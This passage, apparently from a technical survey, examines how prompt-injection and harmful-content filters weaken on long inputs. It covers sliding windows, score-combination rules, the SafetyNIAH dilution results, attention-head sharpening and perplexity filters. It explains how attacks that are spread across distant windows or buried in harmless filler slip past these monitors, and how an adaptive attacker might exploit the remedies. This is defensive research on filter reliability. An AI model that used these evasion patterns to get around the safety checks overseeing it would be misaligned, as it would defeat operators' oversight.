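The assumption that windows are independent is only approximate, for two reasons. Neighbouring windows share text, about a tenth with SusFactor's settings and half with HaloGuard's. Windows from the same document also share a subject and style, so a handbook on hacking may trigger the filter many times while a cookbook never does.

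Suppose 2% of a service's documents are about security, and each of their windows has a 50% chance of a false alarm, while no other document causes any. The average false-alarm rate per window is still 1%, but the filter flags nearly all the security documents, so the rate per document is about 2% instead of 36%. Most users see fewer false alarms than the formula predicts, but people who write about security can hardly use the service.

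If all documents have N windows, the rate per document lies between a and N × a, whether or not errors in different windows are independent. At 1% per window and 44 windows, the range is 1% to 44%. A filter with a rate of at most 0.023% per window (1% divided by 44) on the service's own traffic therefore stays within 1% per document, however its errors cluster. The independence formula gives almost exactly the same target.

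An operator can avoid the assumption by testing whole documents. If a filter flags none of about 300 randomly chosen harmless documents, the operator can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 1%. The test documents have to resemble the service's traffic in length and subject, because a filter that flags no cookbooks may still flag security handbooks.

Liu and colleagues tested how splitting affects detection in papers, CVs, code changes and email threads. They divided each document into segments, ran several injection detectors on every segment, and counted the document as malicious if a detector flagged any segment. For most detectors, smaller segments reduced missed attacks but sharply increased false alarms. No detector balanced the two errors well at any segment size.

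That is what the formula predicts, since smaller segments mean a larger N. But segment size can also change a, because the detector has less context for each decision. Part of the explanation is also that some detectors are weak. In the benchmark's main results on synthetic documents, one detector flagged every harmless document and another missed every attack, and splitting alone is unlikely to make either useful. The synthetic part has 100 documents per task, too few to check a 1% target. Even a detector with no false alarms in 100 documents could have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%.

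Splitting can still be worthwhile with a better filter. In tests by Chen and colleagues, splitting recovered much of the detection that guard models lost on long text, though it scored slightly below the filter without splitting on the shortest texts.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system does next. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) describes a method that splits a document into sentences, classifies each one, and joins the clean sentences back together. At about 20 tokens per sentence, the example document has 1,000 sentences. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per sentence, the method would delete one harmless sentence on average. A system that blocked the whole document after any alarm would reject about 63% of such documents. Deletion matters less for a summary than for a contract, where one missing sentence can change the meaning.

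### Combining the scores

The rule "flag if any window is flagged" is the same as taking the highest score and comparing it with the threshold. It ignores how many other windows look suspicious. Three alternatives use more of the scores:

- **Sum of excess scores.** The system subtracts a baseline from each score, ignores negative results and adds up the rest.
- **Top few.** The system averages the highest scores, for example the top three.
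- **Joint rescan.** The system gathers the windows above a low threshold and scores their text again together.

The next table compares them on four invented documents of 44 windows each. Apart from the scores listed, every window scores 0.02. The baseline for the sum is 0.2, and the rescan includes windows above 0.2. The rescan scores are also invented, on the assumption that the second filter can read all the gathered text and score it correctly when there are several pieces.

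| Document | Notable window scores | Highest score (flag at 0.5) | Sum of excess (flag at 1.0) | Mean of top three (flag at 0.38) | Joint rescan (flag at 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack in one place | One at 0.97 | 0.97, caught | 0.77, missed | 0.34, missed | 0.97, caught |
| Attack across several windows | Six at 0.40 | 0.40, missed | 1.20, caught | 0.40, caught | 0.85, caught |
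| Harmless security handbook | Ten at 0.35 | 0.35, passed | 1.50, false alarm | 0.35, passed | 0.30, passed |
| Harmless novel with one odd passage | One at 0.93 | 0.93, false alarm | 0.73, passed | 0.32, passed | 0.93, false alarm |

Using the highest window score as the score for the whole text works well when an attack is in one place, because harmless text elsewhere can't lower it. But one odd passage is enough to cause a false alarm, and several moderately suspicious windows score no higher together than the most suspicious of them does alone.

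Summing the excesses catches the attack spread across several windows, since six excesses of 0.20 add up to 1.20. It also flags the handbook, where ten excesses of 0.15 add up to 1.50. Longer documents have more chances to accumulate excess, so the threshold has to depend on length. It also has to depend on the stride, because when the stride is half the window length, the filter reads most tokens twice and can count the same suspicious sentence twice.

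Averaging the top three scores limits the effect of length and keeps a single odd passage from raising a false alarm, but for the same reason it misses an attack that appears in only one window. Here it separates the spread-out attack from the handbook by only 0.05, so a slightly more technical handbook would be flagged by mistake.

An operator can combine rules, for example by flagging a document if either its highest score or the sum of its scores is too high. In the table, this catches both attacks but also flags both harmless documents. The combined false alarm rate can be as high as the two rules' rates added together, so an operator with a 1% target might allow each rule a rate of 0.5%.

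A joint rescan looks best in the table because its scores were invented on the assumption that the second filter is capable. The six suspicious windows of the spread-out attack contain up to 3,060 tokens, six times what SusFactor can read at once. The system therefore needs a second filter with a longer window, or it has to extract only the most suspicious sentences. When only one window is suspicious, the rescan adds no information, and the same filter will probably repeat its mistake on the novel. Joining distant passages can also create a meaning the author didn't intend.

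To remove injected text, *PISanitizer* (2025) looks for peaks in the attention that a model gives to individual tokens. It merges peaks that are close together so that it treats fragments of one instruction as a unit, then repeats the process in case there are more instructions elsewhere. Merging doesn't help when the fragments are far apart.

Some services don't let the operator choose the rule. When SusFactor runs on the operator's own computer, the software works with a separate score for each window. The hosted version returns only the highest score, so the operator can't add the scores up. 0DIN also doesn't publish the hosted version's window length or stride, so the operator can't work out the longest passage certain to fit in one window. The two versions can also give different results for very long inputs.

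### When no window holds enough evidence

Overlap solves the problem of a passage cut in two, but it doesn't help when the pieces are too far apart to fit in one window. With the shortest possible stride, one token, a filter would make 19,491 passes over the example document and score every unbroken run of 510 tokens. If none of those runs reached the threshold, the filter would not flag the document. A filter with a longer stride would not flag it either, because it would score only some of the same runs.

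The main model reads the whole document and can connect its parts, but a filter that scores windows separately cannot, however well it handles each one. In a contract, for example, a definition on the first page can change the meaning of a clause on the twentieth, and someone who reads each page in isolation will miss the change. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Overflow* that overlapping windows do not protect a system when no single window contains enough evidence of the attack.

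*HaloGuard 1.0* claims that its sliding windows catch harmful requests distributed across a long input. They can do this if at least one window contains a recognisable part of the request. However, the description of the method gives no measured detection rate for such attacks, and overlap alone can't guarantee detection, as shown above.

Lowering the threshold would catch some of these attacks. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.35 for the highest score would catch the attack spread across several windows, but it would also flag the security handbook. With 44 windows per document, even a small increase in the false-positive rate per window greatly increases the rate per document. Using more scores than just the highest, or reading the pieces together, is probably a better tradeoff.

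### Classifiers that judge the pieces together

Developers can also train a classifier to make one decision from all the chunks. This is called multiple-instance learning, in which the training labels apply to a whole group of items, such as a document, and not to the individual items. *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection* (2025) lists document classification and misinformation detection among the method's uses in text, and reports that one application to fake news improved precision.

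*Multi-instance Learning as Downstream Task of Self-Supervised Learning-based Pre-trained Model* (2025) sets out a common version, which Ilse, Tomczak and Welling introduced in 2018. The classifier first turns each chunk k into a list of numbers, h_k, that represents its content. A small neural network then gives the chunk a weight, a_k, between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The representation of the document is the weighted average

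z = a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 + … + a_N h_N

and a final classifier scores z. Training can teach the network to give high weights to suspicious chunks and low weights to filler. Unlike a single score, each h_k can preserve some information about why a chunk looks suspicious, which may help the final classifier recognise pieces that belong together.

Few, if any, published safety filters from 2025 and 2026 appear to combine text chunks this way. The closest measured evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining token scores to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmless long inputs in its tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probes were trained only on shorter inputs, except in the last row of the table below.

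| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Missed attacks in long inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Learned weighted average | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Highest scores, in a probe trained with the weighted average | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores, in a probe trained with the same rule | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 1.23% | 3.03% |
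| Learned weighted average, with long inputs in training | 1.17% | 1.34% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens missed almost every attack because harmless tokens outnumbered the harmful ones. Switching a trained probe to use the highest scores instead caught every attack but flagged nearly half the harmless inputs. Training the probe with that rule from the start cut the false alarm rate to 7.76%, which was still high. Averaging over short runs of tokens and taking the highest average worked much better, probably because one unusual token could no longer cause an alarm by itself.

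The learned weighted average applies the same principle as the formula for z, but to tokens instead of chunks. Its results suggest that a joint classifier trained only on short documents may fail on long ones. With long inputs in its training data, the same type of probe missed 1.34% of attacks instead of 87.88%, while its false-alarm rate rose to 1.17%.

These results may not transfer directly to text chunks. A probe reads activations that the main model computed with access to earlier text, so one token's score can reflect something much earlier in the input, whereas a chunk-based filter computes each h_k from 510 tokens alone. The long attacks in the test also surrounded a harmful request with harmless code, which is a different problem from evidence scattered across the whole text.

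Training on long inputs cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much as training on short ones, largely because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory. A classifier that combines chunks should be much cheaper to train if the chunk filter stays fixed, because the 20,000-token document would need only 44 stored representations instead of 20,000. Collecting enough long documents with reliable labels may be harder, especially documents in which the evidence is spread out.

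## Why detection weakens as harmless text is added

A filter with a longer window avoids having to truncate the input or split it into chunks, but added harmless text can still make it miss a harmful passage. In tests by Chen and colleagues, filters flagged an average of 73% of harmful inputs when the text was 256 words long, but 23% when it was 32,768 words.

### Harmful passages in neutral text

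The tests use the SafetyNIAH (Safety Needle-in-a-Haystack) benchmark. Chen's team took about 15,200 passages that 17 earlier benchmarks had labelled harmful or harmless, and surrounded each one with text from English Wikipedia until the input reached a set length. The set lengths double from 256 words to 32,768. They placed the passage at one of five positions, from the start of the input to the end. Some inputs imitate a user's prompt, and others imitate a question with the main model's response. Each passage appears once with randomly chosen filler and once with filler on a related subject, which makes 30,400 inputs.

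The team removed any piece of filler that any of several guard models flagged, so that a violent passage in a Wikipedia article, for example, would not make the labels wrong. These guard models came from the same list as the filters being tested, so the remaining filler is text that such filters already tend to pass. False alarm rates on ordinary documents may therefore be higher than the benchmark suggests.

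The test covered 13 guard models, two of which ran in both strict and loose modes, making 15 filter configurations. Unsafe recall fell by an average of 50.1 points between the shortest and longest inputs. The table shows seven of the 15 configurations.

| Filter | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words | Unreadable verdicts, 32,768 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
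| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 0% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 7.5% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 39.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

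On short inputs, WildGuard-7B looks slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B. At the longest length, WildGuard caught 2 of 2,200 harmful inputs, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught more than two-thirds. An operator choosing between them on a short-text benchmark would not have seen this difference. Size alone doesn't explain it, because PolyGuard has as many parameters as WildGuard but its detection weakened far less, and the larger LlamaGuard4 did worse than PolyGuard at every length.

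The context window doesn't explain the drop in recall either. WildGuard is built on Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose instruction-tuned version has a window of 32,000 tokens. A 4,096-word input has roughly 5,000 to 7,000 tokens and fits easily, yet WildGuard's recall at that length had already fallen to 13.7%. Only the longest inputs would overflow that window.

Chen and colleagues say recall fell steadily for every filter, but their figures include exceptions. NemotronGuardV2's recall was higher at 32,768 words than at 4,096, and recall for NemotronGuardV3 and LlamaGuard4 rose slightly between 16,384 and 32,768. These small gains followed large losses, so the overall trend is still downward, but a developer can't safely estimate recall at one length by drawing a line through two others.

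The share of harmless inputs that the filters passed hardly changed on average. The paper reports a fall of 1.3 percentage points, but the values for the individual filters average to a rise of 1.3, so the minus sign is probably a mistake. Eleven of the fifteen configurations raised fewer false alarms on the longest inputs than on the shortest, which fits a general drift toward the verdict "safe". The other four raised more, and all four had many unreadable verdicts.

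### Missed harm and unreadable verdicts

The benchmark counts an unreadable verdict as a miss if the input was harmful and as a false alarm if it was harmless. WildGuard's 0.1% therefore reflects both wrong verdicts and unreadable ones.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many harmful inputs got unreadable output from WildGuard and how many it classified as safe. At 32,768 words, the benchmark has 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless inputs, and WildGuard gave unreadable output for about 1,509 of the 3,800. It passed 911 of the harmless inputs, so at most 689 of the unreadable outputs were for harmless inputs and at least 820 were for harmful ones. Between 37% and 69% of the harmful inputs therefore received no readable verdict, and WildGuard classified nearly all the rest as safe.

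Blocking every input without a readable verdict would stop at least 37% of these harmful inputs but also 43% of the harmless ones, so the decisions might be little better than chance. At 32,768 words, ShieldGemma's output was always readable, but it classified every input as safe, including the harmful ones. An operator who checked only for parsing errors would miss this failure.

### Separating dilution from length

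Adding harmless text to a harmful passage makes the input longer and the harmful share smaller, and either change could weaken a filter. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues built a control by repeating the harmful passage until it filled the input, so the length still grows but the harmful share stays at 100%.

| How the input reaches its length | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Fall |
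| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral text around the passage | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| The passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

The first row's figures are higher than the averages for all 15 configurations because it leaves out the two loose modes. If the two effects are additive, length accounts for 17.9 of the 50.9 points and dilution for the other 33.0, or about 65%.

Length may contribute more than repetition tests suggest. Repeating a passage removes the filler, but it also gives the filter hundreds of chances to recognise the same harmful content, which could offset part of the effect of length. A short passage can only fill a long input if it is repeated or other text is added, so the split between the effects of length and filler is an estimate.

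Recall also fell as the harmful passage made up a smaller share of the text. Filters flagged 73.7% of harmful prompts when the passage was at least half the input, but 31.7% when it was less than 0.5%. For harmful responses, recall fell from 83.5% to 33.6%. These figures are consistent with dilution but don't establish it on their own, because the inputs with the smallest shares are also the longest.

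The kind of filler made less difference. In a smaller test of six filters, the team replaced the Wikipedia text with chat conversations, computer code or Chinese text. As the length rose from 256 to 32,768 words, recall fell from 68.7% to 27.3% with conversations, from 83.7% to 49.0% with code and from 71.7% to 38.7% with Chinese. The test used only about 50 harmful passages at each length, so the differences between the three kinds of filler are uncertain, but all three falls are large.

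### Other tests of long inputs

Most independent tests also find weaker detection in long inputs, though not all of the results suggest that dilution is the cause. The closest match is a study by Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They gave three general-purpose models numbered lists of sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments, and asked which were hateful, offensive or toxic. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, for a total of up to 200 sentences. The models then found fewer of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences they flagged were harmless.

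The models' estimates of how many sentences were harmful still stayed close to the true number. They appeared to detect roughly how much harmful text there was without reliably locating it. That failure matters for a filter that has to remove a passage, but perhaps less for one that only has to block the whole input. The lists also mixed unrelated sentences and had a larger harmful share than most long documents with one injected passage would.

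In the same study, Meta's Llama 3 flagged 71% of sentences when it read them one at a time, though only 38% of the dataset was hate speech. Its estimates came much closer to the true share when it read the sentences in longer lists. Surrounding text can therefore make a model more accurate about harmless sentences while making harmful ones harder to find.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports an effect that dilution explains less well. The study looked at retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. The team attached five harmless Wikipedia documents to each of 6,795 harmful questions and checked whether five models used as filters changed their verdicts. On average, 10.9% of the verdicts on questions changed, and 72% of those changes were from correct to wrong. Of the verdicts on the main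 model's responses, 8.4% changed.

Adding one document caused most of the changes in verdicts, and going up to ten caused few more. This suggests that dilution isn't the whole explanation, since verdicts should then have kept changing as documents were added. The first document may have had the largest effect because it turns a bare question into a different kind of input, with instructions and reference material around the question.

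The count of changed verdicts also obscures a trend because it treats corrections and new mistakes alike. As the number of documents rose from one to ten, the share of changes that were new mistakes rose from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4 and from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3. More text therefore continued to make these two filters more likely to miss harm, even where the total number of changed verdicts stayed nearly the same. Giving the models more reasoning effort helped only slightly, as did instructing them to allow for the retrieved documents.

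Their results and those of Chen and colleagues also differ on whether the subject of the filler matters. In SafetyNIAH, filters caught slightly more harm when the filler was on a related subject. In the retrieval test, related documents changed the verdicts of most output filters more often than random ones did. These measures are different, since a changed verdict can be an improvement. The effect was only a few points in both studies.

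Filters can fail on long inputs for reasons unrelated to harmless filler. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested the filter kNNGuard on prompts that were already long, with no added text. kNNGuard compares a model's internal activations for a new prompt with those for 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples. Ronchetti measured the filter with AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

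The part of kNNGuard that reads activations scored 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens, but 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. Dilution is probably not the main cause, because signs of harm were present throughout the longer prompts, and pieces from the start, middle and end were about equally easy to classify. But the 100 reference examples were all short, and activations shift as prompts get longer. When Ronchetti added a second set of longer examples for longer prompts, the score rose to 0.722. Reading the activations every 256 tokens and averaging the two highest scores raised it further, to 0.828.

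This suggests that part of the weakness comes from the reference examples or training data that developers give a filter. Guard models train mostly on short texts, so training them on long ones may help. The Gemini probe that improved sharply once its training included long inputs supports this idea.

Liu and colleagues varied the length of the text around an injected instruction while keeping the paper, the attack and the main model the same. One defence they tested, PromptLocate, runs a detector and then finds and removes the injected text. Attacks succeeded against it 13% of the time when the input was the paper's abstract alone, 19% with two sections added and 45% with the full paper. In the benchmark's main results, the same detector flagged every full paper, so PromptLocate probably failed more often on longer text because it had trouble locating the instruction, not because the detector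 missed it.

MetaSecAlign 8B, a main model trained to ignore injected instructions, failed even more sharply. Attacks on it succeeded 0% of the time with the abstract and 78% with the full paper, so a main model's own resistance can weaken along with the filter in front of it. Liu's team could not tell whether dilution or the position of the instruction caused these failures.

Recall in SafetyNIAH also depended on where the harmful passage was, and the differences grew as inputs lengthened, up to 16,384 words. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that position mattered too, but the pattern was different. A filter's score at one position is therefore a poor guide to its score at another, so developers need to test several positions.

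Martin and Roger report in *Classifier Context Rot* that even frontier models, when used as classifiers, miss dangerous actions by coding agents more often in longer transcripts. *MINE* (2026) introduces a benchmark that could make such comparisons cleaner for prompt injection. It pairs 694 short samples with versions expanded to about 4,000 words, so a developer can test a defence on the same samples at two lengths. Length and dilution still change together in these pairs, so they can't separate the two effects.

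### From attention to verdict

Chen's team also looked inside six of the guard models to find out why detection fell. In their explanation, filler draws the model's attention away from the harmful passage, which lowers the score for "unsafe" relative to "safe" and so changes the verdict.

Attention is the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. When the model processes a token, it gives each token it can see a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A guard model's verdict depends on the last token of its input, because the model's scores for the next word, "safe" or "unsafe", come from there. The attention at that point divides into three parts:

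A_passage + A_filler + A_template = 1

The template is the fixed text around every input, such as the filter's own instructions.

A simplified case shows how filler takes attention away. Leave out the template, and suppose the passage has m tokens and the filler n tokens. Suppose also that each token in the passage gets r times the weight of a filler token. Then

A_passage = m × r / (m × r + n)

If a harmful passage has 100 tokens (m = 100) and each gets 20 times as much attention as a harmless token (r = 20), the passage gets 89% of the attention when there are 240 tokens of filler. With 40,000 tokens of filler, it gets 4.8%. Each harmful token still gets 20 times as much attention as a harmless one, but there are now 400 harmless tokens for every harmful one.

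The measured fall was smaller. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention to the passage dropped by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the model. When the passage was repeated instead, attention to it was higher at the longest length than at the shortest.

For the second step, the team measured the margin between the two scores:

margin = score("unsafe") − score("safe")

Adding neutral filler lowered the margins on harmful inputs in all six models. In several models, many margins dropped below zero, which changes the verdict to "safe". Repeating the passage instead left most models' margins the same or slightly higher.

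An operator who can read these scores might consider a lower threshold for long inputs. This would restore the lost recall with few extra false alarms if the margins of harmless inputs fall as much as those of harmful ones. If the margins of harmless inputs stay the same, a lower threshold would mostly add false alarms. Chen and colleagues measured margins only on harmful inputs, so their results don't show whether lowering the threshold would work.

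### Which parts of the explanation are causal

The evidence that links the three steps is partly correlational. The team compared average attention to the passage, average margin and recall across 48 data points, one for each of the six models at each of eight lengths. Since all three measures fall with length, they would correlate even if none affected the others. The team therefore removed the part of each that length predicts and correlated what was left. The correlations were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall.

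The correlations are fairly strong, but something other than length could still explain all three. Eight of the 48 data points come from each model, so they aren't independent and are weaker evidence than 48 separate measurements would be. The paper describes the pattern as consistent with a causal chain, not proof of one. The link between margin and recall needs less evidence, because the margin determines the verdict almost by definition.

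Two experiments go further by changing the model's processing directly. Both used harmful inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words.

In one experiment, researchers hid parts of the input from the model's attention. The model flagged 47.8% of harmful inputs when everything was visible and 70.2% when only the harmful passage and the template were visible. It flagged 24.0% when an equally short piece of filler was visible instead. Shortening the visible text therefore improved detection only when the harmful passage remained visible. This is good evidence that the filler causes many of the misses.

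The model flagged 24.0% of the inputs when no harmful passage was visible to it. Some of the correct verdicts on long inputs may therefore be false alarms that happened to fall on harmful inputs, in which case the filters recognise even fewer harmful passages than their recall suggests.

The other experiment tested attention more directly. A model computes attention many times in parallel, in units called heads, and only a few of them focus on harmful passages. For each head, the team compared how much attention a token in the passage received with how much a token in the filler received:

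selectivity = (A_passage / tokens in passage) / (A_filler / tokens in filler)

A head that treats all tokens alike has a selectivity of 1. The team ranked the heads at every length and chose the 5% that most consistently ranked highest. Most of these were in the middle to later layers. The same heads generally ranked high in the general-purpose models that developers had turned into the filters, so safety training seems to have strengthened existing heads rather than created new ones.

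The team then multiplied the selected heads' attention to the harmful passage and rescaled the weights so they still added to 1. Doubling the attention raised recall by 1.5 points, and multiplying it by eight raised recall by 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The selected heads affect the verdict, but the gain is less than a third of the 22.5 points that came from hiding the filler. Much of the filler's effect must therefore work through other heads or some other mechanism.

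### Three remedies

The team turned this analysis into two methods that improve an existing filter without retraining it, and a third that chooses their settings.

**Chunked detection** splits the input into disjoint chunks, here of 64 to 512 words, and raises an alarm if the filter flags any of them. A 100-word passage is 0.3% of a 32,768-word document but about 39% of a 256-word chunk, if no cut falls inside the passage. The filter therefore runs on short texts, where it works best.

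**Attention-head sharpening** keeps the input whole and exaggerates the differences in attention within the selected heads. A model calculates attention from a raw score for each token, and sharpening divides those scores by a temperature τ below 1. In the simplified formula, this changes r to r^(1/τ). With τ = 0.5, the ratio of 20 becomes 400, and the passage's share of attention among 40,000 tokens of filler rises from 4.8% to 50%. The method can be used without knowing where the harmful passage is, because it increases the weight of whatever already gets the most attention in those heads. If that is a harmless passage, it gets more weight too.

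**Routing by length** picks the setting for either method from a table with one entry for each range of lengths, separately for prompts and responses. The system works through these steps:

1. The filter reads the whole input as usual.
2. If the verdict is "unsafe", the system keeps it.
3. If the verdict is "safe", the system looks up the setting for an input of that length and type.
4. The filter checks the input again with that setting, unless the table shows that no change works best.

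The team tested the methods on SafetyNIAH and four other sets of long inputs. Two of these contain long versions of model responses, and the other two, MSJ and NINJA, contain jailbreak attempts. For the three sets that include harmless inputs, the measure is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. For example, a filter with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50% has an F1 score of about 62%. The two jailbreak sets contain no harmless inputs, so unsafe recall is the only measure used for them.

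The table gives each filter's average score over the five sets and its gain, in points, from each method with routing.

| Filter | Average score before | Gain from chunked detection | Gain from attention-head sharpening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 42.7 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 39.1 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 55.9 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 63.4 | +22.7 | +6.2 |
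| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.2 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 82.3 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Average | 61.8 | +21.8 | +12.6 |

The weakest filters improved the most, while Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard had little room to improve on these sets. PolyGuard without any remedy scored about as well as LlamaGuard3 with chunked detection. An operator who can choose a filter might therefore gain as much by picking one that handles long text well as by adding a remedy to one that doesn't.

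YuFeng-XGuard's gain from chunked detection comes mainly from one test set, MSJ. 88.1% of its original outputs on MSJ were unreadable, and chunking raised its recall from 10.6% to 100%. Without MSJ, its average gain is about 6 points instead of 22.7. Chunking mostly fixed the model's output format on MSJ, which is useful but is weak evidence about dilution.

Routing contributed much less than chunking. With a single chunk size for all inputs, the six filters' average score rose from 61.8 to 82.2, and the full routing table raised it only to 83.6. An operator could get about 94% of the improvement without building a table. Routing is still useful because it leaves the shortest inputs whole, and splitting those inputs slightly lowers the scores.

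### Token costs and false alarms

With routing, chunked detection processed 1.44 times as many tokens as an ordinary check at 256 words, and 2.94 times as many at 32,768 words. Much of the extra processing comes from reading the text twice, once whole and once in chunks. Most of the rest probably comes from repeating the filter's instructions with every chunk. Sharpening processed 1.48 to 1.76 times as many tokens as an ordinary check, which is fewer than chunked detection processed at 32,768 words.

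Sharpening takes less computation than chunked detection but recovered less accuracy on the longest inputs. At 32,768 words, the average F1 score on SafetyNIAH was 40.2 with neither method, 56.2 with the best sharpening setting and 78.1 with the best chunk size. Sharpening also requires access to the model's attention, so it works only with filters that operators run themselves. Chunked detection works with almost any filter, including a hosted one.

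Sharpening and chunked detection both increased the average false-alarm rate on SafetyNIAH, from 16.9% with neither method to 21.9% with sharpening and 29.4% with chunked detection. For 32,768-word inputs, the rate reached 34.9% with fixed chunks of 512 words and 75.5% with chunks of 64 words.

The paper describes this as a controlled trade-off because precision on SafetyNIAH fell only from 82.4% to 80.3% with chunking. But precision depends on the share of inputs that are harmful, which is 58% in this benchmark. In a service where nearly every document is harmless, almost all the alarms would be wrong at the same false alarm rate.

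False-alarm rates on real traffic might be lower, because many of the benchmark's harmless passages come from collections designed to look harmful. They might also be higher, because the team had removed filler that guard models flagged. Chunking reduced false alarms from 24.9% to 23.7% on one of the two sets of long responses, and sharpening reduced them on both. An operator can't predict from these results whether false alarms will rise or fall, and has to measure them on the service's own documents.

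### Where the results may not apply

All the SafetyNIAH inputs are artificial. A real harmful document is usually related to the text around it, whereas a passage dropped into an encyclopedia article is not. The inserted passage could be easier to notice because it stands out, or harder because nothing nearby supports it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that long inputs collected from real use would be a better test.

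The gains may also depend on how similar the test sets are. The team chose the routing settings on 70% of SafetyNIAH's passages and tested them on the other 30%. The result hardly changed when they divided the passages differently, so the settings aren't fitted to particular passages. But both sets of long responses were built the same way, by placing Wikipedia text around a labelled passage. Only the jailbreak sets were built differently, and they contain no harmless inputs, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. The team applied the remedies to six filters, but not to GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the filter that held up best on long text.

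None of the tests includes an attacker who knows about the remedies and adapts to them. Chunked detection has the same weakness as any method that scores pieces separately. Sharpening relies on a small group of heads, and harmless-looking text that attracts those heads could draw weight away from the harmful passage. With routing by length, an attacker can influence which settings the filter uses by changing the length of the input. The measured gains of 21.8 and 12.6 points therefore apply to attacks that weren't designed to get around these defences, and a determined attacker could probably reduce them.

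## Analysing a long input token by token

Chunked detection and attention-head sharpening both produce one verdict for a whole text or chunk. Token-level methods score each token, so the 20,000-token document gets 20,000 scores. A score can measure how surprising a token is, how likely it is to belong to an instruction, or how strongly the main model's internal state suggests harm at that point. The system then has to decide how to use these scores. Nearly all of them are normal, so averaging them is usually a mistake.

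### Perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. A token's loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so expected tokens have a low loss and surprising ones a high loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. For a text of n tokens, x_1 to x_n,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}))

where the sum runs over all n tokens and p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

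Suppose 19,980 tokens of the example document have a loss of 3 each, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 20. The other 20 tokens are a string of gibberish with a loss of 8 each, or about 1 in 3,000. The average loss is (19,980 × 3 + 20 × 8)/20,000 = 3.005, which gives a perplexity of 20.2, compared with 20.1 without the gibberish. Perplexity varies far more than that between harmless documents, so a threshold on the whole document's perplexity can't detect the string.

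A windowed filter calculates perplexity over short stretches of text and looks for the highest value. The result depends on how much of the window the string fills:

| Text measured | Average loss | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole document | 3.005 | 20.2 |
| 510 tokens, including the string | 3.196 | 24.4 |
| 20 tokens, half of them in the string | 5.5 | 245 |
| The 20 tokens of the string | 8 | 2,980 |

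The string barely changes the perplexity of a window as long as a small classifier's, so the window has to be about as short as the string. But harmless oddities also raise the perplexity of short windows. One rare surname with a loss of 15 raises the perplexity of a ten-token window from 20 to 67.

### The perplexity filters of 2023

Perplexity filters for language models date from 2023, just after researchers showed that a program could search for a string of tokens that made a model comply with a harmful request. The strings were mostly gibberish, so perplexity was an obvious way to detect them.

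Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 such prompts. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially very short ones that contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

To reduce these false alarms, they trained a small classifier on two features, perplexity and length in tokens. It caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set, but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people. Length helped because the attacks added a string to a complete request, while many of the harmless prompts with the highest perplexity were only a few words long. Length does not help with long documents, which are longer than those attacks whether or not they contain an attack.

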